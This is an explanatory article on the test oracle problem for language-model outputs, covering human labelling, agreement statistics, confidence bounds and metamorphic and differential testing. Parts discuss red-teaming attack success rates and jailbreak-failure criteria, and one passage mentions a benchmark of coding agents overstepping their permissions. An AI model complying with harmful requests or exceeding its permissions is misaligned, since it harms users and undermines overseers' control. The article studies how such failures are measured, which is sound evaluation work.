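# The test oracle problem for open-ended generative outputs

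## Test oracles and why generated text lacks them

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever is used to decide whether a program's output on a given test is acceptable. It can be a table of right answers, a second program, a written requirement or a person reading the screen. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle that is both reliable and practical to use. Testers have written about it since the 1970s, and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made it much harder to avoid. These models write free text and code and, once developers connect them to tools, take actions such as sending messages or editing files. An engineer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice can collect ten thousand replies overnight. A person or program then has to judge which replies are dangerous, and every wrong judgment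 affects the measured failure rate.

### Where a verdict can come from

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage, which the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on the site DevelopSense, Howden describes the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of what the program should do. This definition assumes that the tester has an oracle. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker examined programs for which the tester has no oracle, calling them "non-testable programs". The central case is a program that people write to find an answer they don't already know. Course slides by COINSE, a research group at KAIST in South Korea, put most scientific computing in this class. Weyuker observed that testers can still often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton's example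 is a cosine of 4.2, which is wrong for any angle because no cosine exceeds 1.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) formalizes an oracle as a function D that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. D may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some records. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. The paper contrasts D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has except in the most trivial cases.

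Barr and colleagues also sorted oracles by how they are obtained. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification, such as a logical condition that the output must satisfy. A derived oracle draws on another artefact: an earlier version of the program, its documentation, a second program written independently by another team, or known relations between the outputs of several runs (metamorphic testing). An implicit oracle needs only general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. Where none of these exists, a human has to judge the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones and 76 with implicit ones. Only 56 dealt with the lack of any automated oracle, and most of that work was aimed at reducing human effort by making tests fewer, shorter or easier to read.

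Language models have since become oracles themselves. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a model writes the checks for ordinary software or judges its output directly. Most of the sources of authority they found match a class in the older survey. The exception is "model-parametric" authority, where the verdict rests only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies reached verdicts without any specification. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend such an oracle's verdict. "An LLM judged it" describes how the verdict was produced but doesn't show whether the judge applied a written requirement or guessed.

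### A sine, a leap year and a restaurant

How much of this machinery is available depends on the task. A function that computes sines has an exact mathematical specification, and a tester can compare its output with a trusted table or a second library. The one delicate point is choosing the tolerance. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) point out in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that an oracle whose expected value is 1⅓ will reject 1.3334 even where that accuracy is adequate. Even without a table, a tester knows that every sine lies between −1 and 1 and that the sine of zero is zero.

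Suppose a language model is asked whether 1900 was a leap year. Under the leap-year rule, which Mughal and Bilal use as their running example, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the answer is no. The model may phrase this in many ways, but a short program can usually extract the yes or no and compare it with the correct answer. Multiple-choice questions remove the extraction step, because the answer is a single letter. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes checking such answers as trivial.

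A request for advice, by contrast, can have many acceptable answers. NaviQA, one of the test subjects in *STELLAR* (2026), is a dialogue system for commercial vehicles that recommends places to go. If a driver asks it for a nearby Italian restaurant with at least four stars, dozens of replies would do, naming different restaurants in different words. The reply can also go wrong in unrelated ways: it can overlook the minimum rating, propose a route that nobody can drive, or contain offensive language. It might name a restaurant that closed last year, an error that a tester couldn't detect from the reply alone.

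Open-ended text cannot be tested by comparison with an expected output, because a test that required one particular reply would reject nearly all the good ones. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) shows the consequences for collections of deliberately wrong answers. If a script makes each wrong answer by altering a correct one in a fixed way, another script can confirm the alteration. No such check exists when a language model writes the wrong answers on request. When one of these looks broken, somebody must read it to decide whether the model wrote a poor but valid wrong answer or was cut off before finishing. Both methods can have bugs, but they are far easier to find in the scripted method.

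The specification is also vague. A request to "recommend a good restaurant" leaves "good" undefined. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that acceptability can depend on context, phrasing and who is asking. For example, a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same query. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, observe that developers often begin with only a loose idea of what to test, and revise their prompts and tests together as they see what the system does. They propose breaking a goal such as safety into narrower properties, such as not using offensive language and not encouraging harmful behaviour. This helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as offensive.

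Finally, the output changes from run to run. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly, the output often varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces this partly to the way providers process many users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly alters the rounding, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the texts may then diverge completely. The same paper cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one set of tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

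*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, where more than one continuation is plausible. Open-ended advice presumably contains many more such tokens than a one-letter answer does, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* found low consistency even in one-letter answers. As Huo and colleagues note, a test can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system.

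### Judging one output or a set of them

Dobslaw and colleagues build their account of testing around this variation. They define an atomic oracle as one that takes one output and returns one assessment. Some atomic oracles are deterministic. For example, a program that checks whether a reply is valid JSON (a common data format) always gives the same result for the same reply. Others, including human reviewers and language models acting as judges, may assess an identical reply differently the second time.

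An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle many times and combines the results. The tester can run the system again on the same input, which captures variation in its output, or judge the same output again, which captures variation in the judge. These are easy to confuse, but neither kind of repetition measures the other kind of variation. Ten verdicts on a single reply may show that the judge is consistent, but they don't show whether the system's next reply will be acceptable.

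The tester also has to choose a rule for combining the results of repeated runs. In an earlier version of their paper, Dobslaw and colleagues give the example that a JSON format requirement should pass only if no run violates it, while a politeness requirement might pass if most runs meet it. The rule can greatly change how often a system passes. If a system fails on a certain request one time in ten and the judge never errs, a single run passes 90% of the time. Over ten runs, the system passes only 35% of the time if every run must pass (0.9¹⁰), but more than 99% of the time if a majority must.

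The result of a strict rule also depends on how many runs the tester does. A system that fails once in a thousand runs on average has a 99% chance of passing a strict rule over ten runs, but only a 37% chance over a thousand. It is therefore usually more informative to report the failure rate and its uncertainty. Dobslaw and colleagues call rules based on such a rate distributional. They examined six open-source tools for testing LLM software and found that some reported pass rates over a whole dataset, but none had an explicit mechanism for combining repeated runs on the same input.

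### The rates

The failure rate, written θ, is the true share of outputs that are failures under a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution must be stated because the same chatbot has one failure rate on ordinary customer questions and another on questions from people trying to trick it. A grader is an automated oracle, usually a language model or a trained classifier, that gives a verdict on an output. A positive verdict classifies the output as a failure, much as a positive medical test means that the patient appears to have the disease.

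Suppose that a grader judges 1,000 outputs, and that 50 of them really are failures.

| | Truly a failure | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 40 | 57 | 97 |
| Grader passes it | 10 | 893 | 903 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The failure rate in this sample is 50/1,000, or 5%. The flagged rate, p, is the share of outputs that the grader calls failures, 97/1,000 or 9.7%. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that the grader flags, 40/50 or 80%. The false positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader flags, 57/950 or 6%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, 40/97 or about 41%.

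Precision, unlike sensitivity and the false positive rate, depends on how common failures are. If only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were failures, a grader with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would flag about 4 real failures and 60 acceptable outputs, and its precision would drop to about 6%. A grader that looks useful on a test set with many failures can therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

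In software testing, Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. In the table, a sound oracle would have a zero in place of the 10, and a complete one would have a zero in place of the 57. They note that testers mostly design oracles to be complete, and that sound oracles are rare in practice because an oracle often observes only part of what a program does. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles in general as heuristics that help testers make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one.

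Filling in the table requires the true labels. In practice, testers use the judgment of trained people or experts instead and call it the reference label.

A sample also gives only an estimate of the rate in the wider population of outputs. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true rate 95% of the time over many repeated samples. For x failures in n independent outputs, with x not too small, the usual approximation is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r = x/n is the observed rate. With 50 failures in 1,000 outputs, this gives 3.6% to 6.4%. Halving the width takes four times as many outputs. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which outputs are sampled. The same formula applied to the flagged rate gives 7.9% to 11.5%, which excludes the 5% of outputs that really failed.

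### When nothing fails

The approximation does not work when a test finds no failures. With r = 0, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the system is certain never to fail. Surgeons had the same problem in the 1990s, when reports of new keyhole operations listed no deaths or serious injuries. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983.

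The derivation is short. If the true failure rate is θ, a single output is acceptable with probability 1 − θ, and n independent outputs are all acceptable with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The higher θ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so nθ ≈ 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n.

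This is the rule of three. Eypasch recommends it for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with 14% from the exact calculation. For published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations that reported no major injury to a blood vessel leading to death or the loss of a limb, the rule gave upper limits from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. For a language model, 300 clean outputs support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. To show that failures occur less than once in a million outputs, a developer needs about three million clean ones.

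The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the stated distribution. Three thousand replies to the same ten prompts do not meet this condition, because they provide little evidence about other prompts. The rule also assumes that the oracle would have caught any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report gives zero events. If an oracle misses half of all failures and never raises a false alarm, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

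## Human labels: defining failure, disagreement and cost

People read outputs and apply a written criterion to produce the reference labels, which stand in for the true ones. The failure rate depends on how the testers word the criterion, where they set the cut-off, whom they hire and what they do when two labellers disagree.

### Writing the criterion

Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Red-teaming papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful response. This is the model's failure rate under attack.

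In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should define success before they choose how to measure it. A criterion can be precise but useless, as in their example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge can also apply a sensible criterion wrongly. More careful labelling reduces the judge's errors but doesn't fix a bad criterion.

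Many researchers do not define the harm they are testing for. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever definition the judging model applied.

For their own experiment, the first author labelled 520 responses as a pilot, wrote a criterion based on that pilot, and finalized it before labelling 1,040 new responses. The criterion is based on whether the model did what the request asked and whether the result could plausibly cause harm. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response is a failure if the model agrees and gives steps, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the content must plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke is acceptable. One model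 agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce, which is acceptable under the criterion because the model did not carry out the request.

Splitting a criterion into separate questions can also make labellers more consistent. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected labels for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a pilot, ten labellers answered a single yes-or-no question, and their agreement was only 0.175 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about when criticism of immigration policy became an attack on immigrants.

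The team then asked whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. A new group of labellers reached 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. These labellers had also passed a qualification test, so the new questions may not explain the whole improvement.

### Setting the cut-off

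Labellers often rate outputs on a scale, and the tester then chooses the level at which an output counts as a failure. Suppose they sort 1,000 replies to harmful requests as follows.

| Level | The reply | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | 880 |
| 2 | Refuses but adds general background | 50 |
| 3 | Complies in part | 40 |
| 4 | Complies with most of the request | 20 |
| 5 | Complies in full | 10 |

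If only full compliance counts as a failure, the failure rate is 1% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.6%). If partial compliance also counts (level 3 and above), the rate for the same model, replies and labels is 7% (5.4% to 8.6%). The intervals don't overlap because they don't reflect the choice of cut-off.

Wan and colleagues found a similar effect in real scores. They had the language model GPT-4o rate their 1,040 responses for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. With a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off they tried, because most scores were near one end of the scale or the other. A tester who has kept the original scores can run this check without rating the responses again.

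The right cut-off depends on which outputs the tester wants to prevent, so more data cannot settle it. Two studies with different cut-offs measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing their results is like comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year rate under another. A single scale can also give the same score to a complete fake review and half of a weapon design. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the degree of compliance and the severity of the content separately.

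### Testing labellers and combining their votes

Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid study participants. As a qualification test, all eight labelled the same 50 comments, mixed with attention checks that told them which answer to select. The team excluded one person who got only two of three checks right, and another who passed the checks but agreed too little with the others about negative portrayal.

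The second exclusion is harder to defend. The labeller may have been careless in a way the checks missed, or may have read the question differently. If the labeller read it differently, the exclusion raised the measured agreement without making the labels more accurate.

The remaining six all labelled a further 200 comments. Three people labelled each of another 950, and one person labelled each of the last 3,800. The team used the 1,200 comments with several labels as its test set and took the majority vote as the reference label. To check these labels, an expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier votes. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them overall, with 96.3% agreement where the vote was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split.

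A majority vote hides disagreement among labellers, which can warn testers that a label is contested. For example, all six labellers agreed that the comment "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a German political party) refers to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrays them negatively. The comment received the same final label as comments on which nobody disagreed. Testers who keep the individual votes can later find the contested outputs and send them to an expert or back to the labellers for discussion.

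### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two labellers, or a labeller and a grader, give the same label. It is easy to understand but misleading when failures are rare. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the first author labelled 48 of 1,040 responses as failures. OpenAI's Moderation service, an automated classifier, caught only 13 of these failures and flagged 45 acceptable responses, yet it agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95.4%.

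Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the human and the classifier each labelled at random at their own overall failure rates. The human called 4.6% of the responses failures, and the classifier flagged 5.6%. By chance, they would agree on "failure" for 0.3% of responses and on "acceptable" for 90.1%, so Pₑ is about 0.903. Kappa is then (0.923 − 0.903)/(1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of exactly 0. The best of the eight evaluators in the study, a GPT-4o prompt with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer, had a kappa of 0.81.

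Kappa also has a weakness, because it can change with the number of failures in a set even when the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate stay at 80% and 6%, as in the earlier example.

| Failures per 1,000 outputs | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.0% | 0.74 |
| 50 | 93.3% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 93.9% | 0.11 |

The grader's error rates are the same in every row, yet raw agreement rises and kappa falls sharply. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that overstep their permissions, one model grader had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels for file reading. For two kinds of violation that agents rarely committed, its kappa was slightly below zero despite high raw agreement.

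Researchers disagree about which agreement statistic to use when one label dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa on the grounds that it is robust when failures are rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa to distinguish real inconsistency from the prevalence effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, that stay high when one label dominates.

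That stability is a drawback when the aim is to find rare failures. The program that never flags anything would score 0.91 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1 against the labels of Wan and colleagues. The four counts behind the agreement figure are more informative, because readers can use them to calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate. Testers should also report these counts for each criterion, because agreement can vary. In the psychosis study, kappa between the human consensus and individual model judges averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across criteria and judges.

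### Mistakes and criteria that allow two answers

Labellers sometimes disagree because one of them has misread a reply, and that person would probably correct the label on a second reading. Other disagreements persist however carefully people read. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture in which people read it, and one person may find a long answer helpful while another finds it tiresome. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a criterion has several valid interpretations, so a labeller may consider more than one label correct.

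A form that offers only "failure" and "acceptable" hides these cases. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers choose "failure" for a reply. The 60 might be sure it is a failure and the other 40 sure it is acceptable, or all 100 might find both labels reasonable and 60 happened to pick "failure". The form records the same votes either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove in the first version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), that nobody can recover the labellers' real views from such votes, even if no labeller makes a mistake. They recommend adding a "maybe" option or letting labellers select every label they find reasonable.

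They also simulated the labelling process. A decision based on one person's label differed from the decision of the whole labeller population on 30% of items. The rate is probably lower for ordinary test sets, because the simulation drew opinions at random and so produced many contested items. When the task was to choose the best grader, one label per item with a "maybe" option worked as well as three without it.

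Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, graders selected with the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the fuller labels. A tester who collects fuller labels must still decide what share of labellers has to find "failure" reasonable before the output counts as a failure. Guerdan and colleagues describe this second cut-off as a policy decision.

Medicine provides the largest set of expert disagreements. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether model responses met criteria such as referring an emergency to urgent care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement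 between physicians and OpenAI's model grader. At least half of the cases had only two judgments, so a majority vote could not settle disagreements on them.

Careless or unusually strict physicians explain little of the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones.

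Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, but real uncertainty in the medical evidence had no measurable effect. Testers can therefore prevent some disagreement by giving labellers fuller scenarios, though the gain may be small because these information gaps explained only about 3% of the variance.

### What labels cost

Human labels for 5,000 comments in the TikTok study cost $416, or 8.3 cents per comment, including the platform's fee. Labellers earned £9 an hour. Some comments had three or six labellers, so there were 8,150 judgments in all, which works out at about 5 cents and 11 seconds of paid time each. GPT-5.2 labelled comments for about a tenth of a cent each.

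Classifiers trained on a large set of these cheap labels mostly outperformed those trained on the smaller human-labelled set. But Hakimi and colleagues needed the 1,200 comments that several people had labelled to show this, and they conclude that humans remain essential as evaluators.

Eleven seconds is enough to label a comment of about 13 words, but not a page of medical advice or a working program. If a specialist who charges $150 an hour needs ten minutes per output, each label costs $25, and two labels on each of 1,000 outputs cost $50,000. Detailed criteria add to the work. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, reports that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. ClinConsensus itself has 75,000 criteria for 2,500 cases, so fully checking one response takes an average of 30 judgments.

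Expertise is also necessary because an unqualified labeller may not notice a failure. Wan and colleagues observe that someone with programming experience can judge whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. In biology and computer security, checking whether instructions work could require a laboratory or an isolated computer system, and the test itself might be dangerous. The rule that any steps towards a weapon count as a failure makes such tests unnecessary, but harmless nonsense then counts as a failure too.

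Hakimi and colleagues warn that prolonged exposure to hostile content carries psychological risks for labellers, and they let theirs pause or withdraw without penalty.

### When the reference label is wrong

Even a careful process leaves some wrong reference labels, and these distort the measured accuracy of any grader tested against them. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 outputs are failures. A labeller misses 5 of them and wrongly labels 19 (2%) of the 950 acceptable outputs as failures. Of the 64 outputs now labelled as failures, 45 are real failures.

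A perfect grader flags all 50 real failures, but only 45 of them are among the 64 reference failures. The tester would therefore measure its sensitivity as 45/64, or 70%, and wrongly conclude that it misses nearly a third of all failures. Most of this distortion comes from the 19 acceptable outputs wrongly labelled as failures. Although they are a small fraction of all acceptable outputs, there are many of them relative to the 50 real failures.

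A grader that made exactly the same mistakes as the labeller would appear perfect, with a sensitivity of 100% and no false positives, but it would miss 10% of failures, and 30% of the outputs it flagged would be acceptable. Real graders are unlikely to match a labeller's mistakes exactly, but they can share some, for example if both accept a fluent fabrication as fact. Labellers who see the grader's verdict first may also follow it, so Wan and colleagues hid all automated verdicts from the person labelling.

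Removing contested outputs from the reference set can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. The TikTok expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the unanimous comments but on only 88.3% of the whole sample. A grader tested only on unanimous cases would probably score higher in the same way, but in use it would also have to grade the difficult cases.

Testers sometimes ask an expert to review the outputs on which the grader and the reference label disagree. In the example, this would show that the perfect grader was right, because all 24 wrong labels are among the disagreements. It would not expose the grader that copies the labeller, because the two never disagree. To find shared errors, the expert must also review a random sample of the outputs on which the grader and the label agree.

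## Checks that compare a system's outputs with each other

Testers can detect some failures without a reference label. If a model generates one reply in which 1900 was a leap year and another in which it wasn't, at least one reply is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the rule for leap years. Testers can look for such contradictions by changing the question, using a second system, or running the same system again. These checks need few human labels, so testers can apply them to far more outputs than people could read. However, the checks miss errors that stay the same across outputs.

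### Metamorphic relations

T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. For example, suppose a program computes sines to 100 digits and the tester has no table precise enough to check them. The tester does know that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, and so runs the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

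An equation used in this way is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the system, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up input, which the tester usually makes by transforming x₁. Whenever the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ, and the test reports a violation if they do not. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is equality.

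A violation means that at least one output is wrong, but doesn't show which. The absence of a violation is much weaker evidence of correctness, because a program that returned 0 for every input would also satisfy this relation.

### Relations for language models

A simple relation for a language model is that paraphrasing a question shouldn't change the answer. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The model answered "neither", but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence followed. "Neither" was right, because the man in the text was playing but not necessarily performing. The test detected the inconsistency by comparing the two answers, so it didn't need the correct one.

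Another relation adds an irrelevant sentence to a passage, which also shouldn't change the answer. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) swaps names or attributes such as religion and checks for changes in content or tone that the swap doesn't justify. Such a change is itself the failure, whereas a difference between the answers to a factual question and its paraphrase is only evidence that one of them is wrong.

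Some relations require the output to change. *MORTAR* (2024), a method for testing dialogue systems, shuffles, removes or repeats the questions in a conversation. "How old is he?" may refer to Alex in the original order and to Bob in the new one, so the two answers should differ. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a multilingual safety benchmark by Xing and colleagues. Its seven relations check whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when testers alter the prompt in controlled ways.

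### Deciding whether two texts are the same

Exact comparison works for labels but not for free text. When Romero-Arjona and colleagues tried it on one of their relations, it flagged every pair because no two replies were identical.

A common alternative is an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then calculates a similarity score, and the tester chooses a cut-off. Cho and colleagues counted two texts as the same only if they scored above 0.8. *MORTAR* uses 0.6, the cut-off that best matched human judgments of 160 replies. Even so, its test reported a violation for an acceptable reply. The reference answer was "In their home", and the system replied with a full sentence naming a couple, their home and its county, which scored 0.56.

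Testers can also ask a language model to compare the replies. Romero-Arjona and colleagues tested whether this is easier than judging a single reply. Showing the judge both prompts and both replies raised average sensitivity across nine models from 40% to 83%. However, the published figures imply that the average false positive rate also rose, from about 16% to 53%, so Youden's J (sensitivity minus false positive rate) improved only from 0.24 to 0.30. The benefit was much larger for Llama 3.3, the judge the researchers chose for their main experiment. Its sensitivity rose from 20% to 67%, while its false positive rate rose from near zero to about 15%.

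Any method of comparing outputs is itself a grader that can make mistakes. Terragni (2026) writes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. For AI agents, testers can sometimes avoid comparing text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that instead compares the end states an agent's actions produce, in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies.

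### How many violations are real

Three studies had people check a sample of the reported violations.

| Study | Relations | Tests | Systems | Violation rate | Violations that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 36 | 561,267 in total | 3 | 18% | 62% of over 900 |
| Romero-Arjona and colleagues | 14 | 36,850 in total | 11 | 29% | about 80% of 670 |
| *MORTAR* | 4 | 3,500 dialogues per system | 8 | 30% | 76% of 120 |

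Romero-Arjona and colleagues report a precision of 92%, which excludes 86 flagged tests that had a flawed prompt or an unusable reply. Counting those as false alarms lowers precision to the 80% in the table. *MORTAR* still relies partly on reference answers, because two of its four relations compare replies with answers from the original dataset.

Cho and colleagues selected their 36 relations from 191 that they found in 44 papers. The violation rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, reports false-alarm rates of 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. The team checked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, however many violations there were, so the 62% is not the precision for the whole set of violations.

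The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. One relation, which introduces a misspelling, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from questions with several right answers. For example, a model may describe the relationship between Charles I and Charles II as "son" in one reply and "successor" in the next. In the fairness tests, adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for personal development tips gave the model a good reason to change its advice.

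Whether a test produces a violation also depends partly on chance. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that had produced a violation and reran each nine times. Only 28% produced a violation in all ten runs, and 38% did so in five or fewer. A single run therefore mixes the effect of the changed input with ordinary variation between runs. To separate them, a tester can also repeat the source input unchanged and see how often the answer changes.

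The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the 18% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The share of false alarms may apply to them better, since it was similar for all three models and varied much more by task.

### Comparing independently built systems

A pseudo-oracle is a second system that does the same job as the system under test. In differential testing, the tester gives both systems the same input and compares their outputs. As *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains, different outputs mean that at least one implementation has a bug, while matching outputs only suggest that both are correct.

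A match between systems' outputs is weaker evidence that the outputs are correct if the systems are likely to make the same mistakes. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined the tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, and found that about a fifth of their oracles compare outputs between systems. The tests often take their reference outputs from Transformers, the library on which vLLM is built. Such a comparison can reveal errors that vLLM adds, but it can't reveal errors that vLLM inherits from Transformers.

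The same problem arises when a tester asks one language model to write several programs for the same specification. If the model misunderstands the specification, it may write the same bug into every program, although *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* treats each one as an independent attempt. Zheng and colleagues describe a variant in which the tester paraphrases the request for each program and then compares the programs' outputs on random inputs. This could expose a misunderstanding that depends on the wording, but not one that occurs with every paraphrase. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes methods that go further and take the most common output as the expected one. A shared bug can then make the tester reject the only correct program.

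For text, the tester can put the same question to two different language models and compare the answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at short factual questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A second model would therefore have exposed most of these errors, although a person would still have had to find out which model was wrong. The overlap may be larger between models with more similar training. Shared errors also cause problems when models grade outputs.

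Differential testing is much less useful for open-ended requests, where two different replies may both be right. The tester can compare specific claims instead, such as whether a restaurant is still open, but must extract those claims from the text and decide whether they conflict.

### Sampling one system repeatedly

The tester can also give one system the same input several times, with the temperature above zero. The idea is that the model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned it, and will give different answers if it hasn't. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods. SelfCheckGPT samples several replies and looks for sentences in one reply that the others contradict or fail to support. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of the replies are spread.

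*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation of semantic entropy. The tester samples K replies and uses a language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to sort them into groups. Two replies belong together if each follows from the other. If pₖ is the share of replies in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose ten replies fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy H is then −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if no two did. The tester flags replies when H is above a chosen cut-off.

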